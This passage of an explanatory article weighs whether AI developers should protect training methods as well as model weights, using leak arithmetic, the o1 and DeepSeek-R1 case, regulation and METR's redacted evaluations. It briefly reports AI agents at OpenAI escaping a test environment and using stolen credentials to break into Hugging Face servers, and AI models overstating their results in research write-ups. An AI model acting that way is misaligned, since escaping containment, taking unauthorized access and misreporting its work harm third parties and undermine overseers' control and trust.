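| 2 | Share sensitive research only with teams that need it; encrypt devices; train staff to recognize spying |
| 3 | Create formal compartments with code words; ban personal devices and memory sticks; monitor staff for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Disconnect the most sensitive systems from the internet; require two people for access; search staff as they leave; approve their foreign travel |
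| 5 | Ban remote work on secret methods; restrict access to people with security clearance; possibly house staff on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that frontier developers could probably start on the first three levels now, and that many already have most of the measures in the first two. Level 3 would noticeably restrict daily work. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company operates and take years to prepare, and they might require government help.

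At level 4, staff would have to report relationships that might expose them to pressure, and could not use AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers. The company might also set "canary traps" by giving different groups of people slightly different versions of a secret document. If one version turns up outside the company, the company can tell which group it came from. Finding that copy may also be the first sign of a theft, which can otherwise go unnoticed for a long time. Prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying secrets about the company's AI computing systems in May 2022. He pasted them into a notes application on his work laptop and saved the notes as new files. Google did not detect his uploads until December 2023, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

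The experts broadly agreed on the first two levels but argued about measures that were expensive or would slow research. Most experts with a background in intelligence considered soundproof and radio-shielded rooms essential against foreign states. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that such rooms were worth the cost. They disagreed more about whether a given secret was valuable enough to justify the measures than about what the measures would achieve or cost.

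### How compartmentalization works

Compartmentalization becomes stricter from level 2 upwards. At level 2, managers share sensitive work only with people who need it, mainly out of habit. At level 3, the company lists its compartments and the people allowed into each, and its computers enforce the lists. At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a stolen key opens only one of them. At level 5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

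Suppose that 500 people know a company's whole training recipe and that each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year. The formula for how long groups keep secrets gives a 99% chance that the whole recipe leaks within the year. Now divide the recipe into five parts, each known to 100 people. Every part still has a 63% chance of leaking, but the chance that all five leak is only

$$0.634^5 \approx 10\%$$

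The company still loses about three of the five parts on average. Compartmentalization mainly prevents a thief from getting everything at once, which helps most when the parts are of little use separately. It does much less to protect a method like Muon, which is valuable on its own and too small to divide.

The calculation also assumes that nobody needs to know all five parts. If 20 people do, there is an 18% chance that at least one leaks the whole recipe. The study says level 5 would be particularly hard for AI research because people often have to combine ideas from different areas. If data specialists cannot talk to architecture specialists, they may repeat each other's failed experiments or miss an improvement that depends on both.

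### Disclosure, inference and rediscovery

A training method can become known in three ways. Someone who knows it may disclose it by publishing, selling or mentioning it, or by taking it to a new employer. Outsiders may infer it from the product. Another researcher may also discover it independently. Security measures can reduce disclosure, and careful product design can reduce inference, but neither prevents independent discovery.

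This puts a ceiling on what secrecy can achieve. Let *d*, *i* and *r* be the average number of times per year that disclosure, inference and rediscovery would each reveal the method. If these rates are constant and independent, the method stays secret on average for

$$\frac{1}{d+i+r} \text{ years}$$

If *d* = 1, *i* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.5, for example, the method stays secret for six months on average. Perfect security against leaks would extend this to a year, and if the product also revealed nothing, to two years. Further security would not help after that, because rivals would still rediscover the method at the same rate.

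Outsiders can independently invent a method even when its holders keep it secret, as happened in cryptography. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, devised a cipher with two keys, one of which could be public. GCHQ kept his work secret until December 1997, but Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT invented essentially the same cipher, now called RSA, in 1977, less than four years after Cocks.

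Some rediscoveries take longer. By 1974, designers at IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers by tracking how small changes to a message affect the result. They kept it secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Shamir published the technique in 1990, 16 years later. It probably helped keep the technique secret that few people outside governments worked on ciphers in the 1970s.

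AI has far more researchers working on the same problems, and they can rediscover a method very quickly. In February 2023, three months after the Google researchers described speculative decoding, a DeepMind team published nearly the same method, which it had developed independently. If the first team had kept the method secret, it would have gained only a few months.

Secrets can also come out quickly. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023 without describing its architecture. In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it said were the details, including how GPT-4 divided its work among groups of weights called experts. OpenAI did not confirm them, but if they were correct, the secret lasted 11 months after training and four months after release.

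Like the record of broken ciphers, these cases leave out the secrets that survived. The dates show that some important methods stay secret for only months, but not how long secrecy typically lasts.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented recent case is the reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning before answering. It did not publish the details of the training method. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

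DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, it published a training method and the weights of its finished model, DeepSeek-R1.

The core of DeepSeek's method is simple. The model tries the same problem several times, and a program checks each answer. The training software then scores every attempt by comparing its reward with the average for the group:

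$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. With this method, an experimental version of the model called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 71% on a difficult mathematics competition, without having been given any worked examples of reasoning.

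It is hard to say which of the three routes DeepSeek took. Every rival learned from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning worked for reasoning, which saved them from exploring many dead ends. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders easily notice and reverse engineer. But DeepSeek had already published its scoring rule in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so it did not need OpenAI for that part. Moonshot published a reinforcement learning recipe for its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day that DeepSeek published its recipe, which makes a single leak a less likely explanation.

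Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models for distillation. DeepSeek later denied having deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's reasoning. Both of OpenAI's statements could be true, since a company can discover a method independently and still train on a rival's outputs.

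The length of the delay also depends on the date it is measured from. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had made a breakthrough in mathematical reasoning called Q*. Reuters later described this as an early stage of the project that led to o1. Measured from that first report, OpenAI had the idea largely to itself for at least 14 months, most of them before it released a product. Delaying the release might have kept the secret longer, but OpenAI would have earned nothing from the model in the meantime.

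Within a week of DeepSeek's publication, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had reproduced the basic effect in a small model that played a number game. The group said the computing cost less than $30. A small demonstration is much easier to build than a frontier model, but it was enough to confirm that the method worked and to let other researchers start improving it.

### What a seven-month lag measures

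The gap between leading developers and their followers may suggest how long methods stay secret, though it doesn't measure this directly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models with downloadable weights were about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The two estimates compare different groups of models, so they don't show that the lag doubled between October and January.

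Even a precise lag says little about leaks. RAND's researchers estimate that better methods improve efficiency about threefold a year and that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold. Together they increase a developer's effective computing power about 15-fold a year. Imagine a follower that learns every method immediately but always has a fifth of the leader's hardware. It reaches the leader's present position after

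$$12 \times \frac{\ln 5}{\ln 15} \approx 7 \text{ months}$$

In this case the methods are not secret at all, and hardware explains the whole lag. Another follower could have as much hardware as the leader but learn each method late. It would have to learn the methods about 17 months late to be seven months behind overall, because new methods account for only part of the progress. A seven-month lag is therefore compatible with methods that leak at once and with methods that stay secret for almost a year and a half.

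Other factors distort the figure. Distillation can shrink the lag even while the leader's methods stay secret. A leader may hold back its best model for months, which makes the public gap look smaller than the real one. A follower may train its models to do well on the tests researchers use to measure the lag.

To measure secrecy more directly, researchers would have to record when one company first used each method and when a rival first did. The companies know some of these dates but have little reason to publish them, and a company that learned a method from a leak has good reason to keep the date private.

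### Can AI rediscover a secret method?

If AI systems can do research, they may make rediscovery much faster. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) tested this by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

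On this evidence, a rival could not yet have recovered the method just by giving an AI system a budget and a goal. But Epoch AI tested only one method, and a rival can run many agents at once and have skilled researchers choose the promising results. A rival also often knows something about the method already, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI's announcement.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already had information about the human method. They did better but still did not fully solve the task. Making a method work evidently takes more than knowing about it, as the Corson panel said about know-how in 1982. A developer may keep part of its advantage for a while after the main idea gets out, because details such as settings, failed attempts and the order of steps can take rivals longer to work out.

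AI systems have done better at improving methods that people already understand. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how a system called TTT-Discover rewrote a piece of code used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The new version was more than 15% better than the best human one. The experts who set the task said the system used a strategy similar to that of the best human programmers but carried it out better. A rival with such a system could quickly refine a method it had only heard described, so even a vague leak would become more useful.

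Faster rediscovery also shortens the time a method can stay secret, even with perfect security. In the earlier example, a method that never leaked and could not be inferred stayed secret for two years on average. If AI made rediscovery four times as fast, that average would fall to six months, however strict the company's security was.

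## Should developers protect weights alone, or methods as well?

A developer can protect its weights and methods to different degrees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that keeps its weights at security level 4 and its methods at level 2 because it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. They do not recommend any particular combination. Others do make recommendations, but they disagree about which to guard first and whether to guard methods at all.

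### Four answers

People who would protect weights first argue, as RAND did in 2024, that a thief can use stolen weights immediately and that few employees need read access to them. More thieves could also make use of weights, since a criminal group could rent enough chips to run a stolen model, but only a well-funded developer with its own engineers can do much with a training method.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued almost the reverse in June 2024. He thought stealing GPT-4 would do little for China without the methods used to build it. In his view, the methods developers were then inventing needed strong protection years before the weights did, because they would go into later and far more powerful models. He estimated that good secrecy could be worth as much as having ten or even a hundred times more computing hardware. By comparison, American chip controls perhaps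 tripled the cost of computing for Chinese developers.

His estimate depends on keeping secrets for a long time. If methods improve efficiency threefold a year, a tenfold advantage requires a rival to miss

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

of progress. DeepSeek published its reasoning method 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. Aschenbrenner could answer that developers guarded their methods badly. He thought that thousands of people had access to the most important ones, although only dozens needed the details of any given breakthrough. He also pointed to trading firms, which stay ahead even though an employee could give away their advantage in an hour's conversation. But DeepSeek had published part of its method before o1-preview came out, and better security at OpenAI could not have prevented that.

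Some AI safety researchers want developers to protect weights first and methods soon afterwards. They expect AI to make AI research perhaps ten times as fast, and by then they want developers to be able to protect weights from the most capable states. A rival that stole the weights at that point could use them to do AI research as well as to offer a product. Aschenbrenner feared this theft more than any other, so he disagrees with these researchers mainly about what to do before then. A more basic objection is that nobody can keep a file in constant use safe from such a state for two years, so preparing for the theft would be wiser.

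Developers of open models doubt that secrecy about methods achieves much. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the advantage of a closed model is temporary and that a company's lasting advantage is its staff's know-how. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued the same year that closing American models would deny them to universities and small companies but not to China, whose spies could steal them anyway. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released.

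Other critics worry about concentrated power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that efforts to stop AI from spreading are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a few companies. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to seize power. They want several independent parties to have access to the best systems and to know what those systems can do. A developer could provide that access and information without publishing its training methods, so their argument counts more against keeping capabilities secret than against keeping methods secret.

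### One budget, two groups of people

Suppose a developer has $50 million a year to make its own people less likely to leak secrets. It can spend the money on the 50 people who can copy its weights or on the 1,000 who know its methods. Without the money, each person has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others. Spending $50,000 a year on one person halves that chance, and further spending helps less and less. With *s* dollars per person, the chance is

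$$p = \frac{1\%}{1 + s/50{,}000}$$

All these figures are only illustrations. They give the following results:

| | 50 holders of weights | 1,000 holders of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per person | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Each person's chance of leaking | Falls from 1% to 0.05% | Falls from 1% to 0.5% |
| Average number of leaks a year | Falls from 0.5 to 0.02 | Falls from 10 to 5 |
| Chance of at least one leak in a year | Falls from 39% to 2.4% | Falls from 99.996% to 99.3% |

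Spending the security budget on the weights nearly removes the risk to them, while spending it on the methods hardly changes the chance that they get out. If a single leak gives away all the methods, the methods would have to be worth 56 times as much as the weights to justify spending the budget on them instead.

However, a researcher who moves to a rival usually takes only some of the methods. If every leak reveals a different one, spending the money on guarding methods prevents five losses a year, while spending it on the weights lowers the chance of losing them by 37 percentage points. Guarding the methods is then better if the average method is worth more than about 7% as much as the weights. Some methods are probably worth that much. Muon's saving equals about one month of progress from better methods and more hardware combined. Stolen weights might let a rival catch up by seven months,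 so Muon would be worth roughly 15% as much. Few methods are as good as Muon, though, and the comparison leaves out criminals and terrorists, who could misuse the weights but have no use for Muon.

The leak rate matters just as much. In a very disciplined organization, each person might have a 0.01% chance of leaking in a year. The same spending would then cut the chance of losing the methods from 9.5% to 4.9%, and the chance of losing the weights from 0.5% to 0.02%. Even if one leak gives away every method, the money is better spent on protecting methods unless the weights are worth about ten times as much as the methods.

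A developer would often do best to split its budget between weights and methods. At the original 1% rate, the first $10 million spent on the weights lowers the risk from 39% to 9.5%, and the remaining $40 million lowers it only to 2.4%. Spending that $40 million on methods instead would prevent 4.4 leaks a year.

The people who want protection from the most capable states have a more demanding goal. One version of it is an 80 to 90% chance that the secret survives two years of determined attack. Counting only leaks by staff, and assuming again that one leak gives everything away, the yearly cost would be:

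| People who hold the secret | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 50 | $9 million to $21 million |
| 100 | $40 million to $90 million |
| 1,000 | $4.4 billion to $9.4 billion |

The cost of protecting a secret rises roughly with the square of the number of people who hold it, because there are more people to pay for and each has to be more reliable. This supports protecting weights first. It also supports Aschenbrenner's point that only dozens of people need the details of a breakthrough, since cutting the number of holders from 1,000 to 100 saves about 99% of the cost. Such cuts may become easier if AI agents do more of the research, although the agents would then need access to the methods.

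Secrecy can also slow research. Aschenbrenner accepted that strict security might slow it by 10%, but thought a country was better off at 90% of its speed with its secrets than at full speed without them. At that rate, a developer loses 1.2 months of progress a year, so a six-month head start from secrecy would be gone after five years against a rival that does its own research. The slowdown does less harm against a rival that only copies, because the rival has less to copy. The case against secrecy is therefore strongest when several strong developers are working on the same problems, as they are now.

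### Most rules single out weights

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased model weights against unauthorized changes or transfer. The law has no similar requirement for training methods. Developers must also report unauthorized access to weights to the state as a critical safety incident, but only if it results in death or injury.

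The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its detailed security measures concern unreleased weights, and it exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. The AI Act requires adequate protection for the most capable models and their physical infrastructure. A non-binding explanatory passage in the Act suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets", so its drafters had methods in mind too.

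The US export rule of January 2025 created a category for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but none for training methods. The government has since abolished the category for weights.

| Rule | Weights | Training methods |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if unreleased | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if unreleased | Not by name |
| US export rule of January 2025 (abolished) | Yes, for the largest closed models | No |
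| US trade-secret law | Yes | Yes |

Trade-secret law is the main exception, because it protects both weights and methods if their owner has taken reasonable measures to keep them secret. Prosecutors used it against Linwei Ding, the Google engineer. But it mostly punishes theft after it happens and does not require developers to guard anything.

Legislators probably chose weights partly because weights are easy to define. An inspector can ask where the copies of a file are and who can open them. Nobody can list every useful idea that a thousand researchers know, and legislators who tried to would run into the same trouble American officials had with their 700-page list of critical technologies.

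### What METR saw and could not publish

Secrecy about methods can also hide evidence the public needs to judge the risks of AI. The clearest case is an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, into how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A small METR team carried it out between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes 11 weeks of work that drew on internal performance data, figures on computing power and staffing, and about 15 interviews. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

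METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

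Anthropic's reason is plausible. Rivals could use data on which kinds of training bring the largest gains to decide what to work on, much as they learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1 that reinforcement learning worked for reasoning. But because of the redactions, readers cannot check an important finding. According to Lorica, the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other developers are included. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Other experts might be able to resolve some of these ambiguities if they could see the data.

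An earlier report shows how much the hidden part can matter. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. The private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered it plausible that the overall effect exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was compatible with these figures but sounded much more certain than the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but METR thought the models might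 already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as a condition of having the report at all, but supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

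Outside scrutiny does not always require redactions on this scale. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied the danger that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. Except where noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference. A developer can often describe how it supervises its agents without revealing how it trains them, but evidence about the speed of AI research is largely evidence about training.

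### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By 1 October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

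OpenAI said three researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. It also said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. OpenAI did not say publicly what information was involved.

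In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and had not been the source of a leak to the press. Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outsiders. OpenAI repeatedly denied this.

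Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company that guards its methods has to act against employees who disclose them improperly. It also has to let some employees discuss confidential work with evaluators, and those conversations may be hard to distinguish from leaks unless the rules are clear. Korbak and colleagues warned that if employees can now be dismissed for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. That concern would remain even if OpenAI had good grounds in these three cases.

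Written procedures could specify in advance who may speak to an evaluator, about what, and who decides in doubtful cases. SB 53 helps only in part. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report serious dangers or violations to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but it does not list outside evaluators among the recipients.

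### Evaluators with inside access

Developers can reduce the drawbacks of secrecy by letting a few trusted outsiders see what the public cannot. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to see this material and publish their evidence and reasoning. Evaluators needed the necessary expertise and could not hold shares in the company. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and had signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

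Sharing methods with evaluators adds little risk of a leak. If 1,000 people already know a developer's methods, telling ten evaluators enlarges that group by 1%. Adding ten evaluators to a group of 50 people with access to the weights would enlarge it by 20%, but evaluators can test a model without being able to copy it. A greater concern is that an evaluator who works with several developers may know the secrets of all of them. Using a separate team for each company would reduce that risk but make it harder for the teams to compare what they had seen.

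Much depends on what evaluators may publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it. It did neither, but readers had to rely on the company's restraint. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers given this information know how far they are relying on METR's judgement, although they still cannot see the missing evidence.

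Evaluators can also criticize a company that gives them access. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's objections included the small sample and framing of a survey of how people used the models.

Trusted evaluators are still only a partial substitute for publication. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that they should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives three reasons:

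- **Developers learn from one another.** Social and legal obstacles make it difficult for competitors to share details privately, so they mostly learn about one another's safety work from public documents.
- **Outside scientists can contribute.** They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but gain less from rapid progress, so they may weigh safety and speed differently.
- **Readers can judge the evaluators.** If evaluators publish only a verdict, a company can choose a lenient one without anybody noticing.

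Cotra accepts that redactions will sometimes be necessary. Developers could limit the damage by setting an end date for each one. Some training methods stay secret for only months, so evidence that would help a rival today may be of little use to that rival in a year, but outside scientists could still use it to check whether the evaluators were right. SB 53 already includes some of the rules this would need, for the safety documents it covers. Developers may redact trade secrets from those documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.
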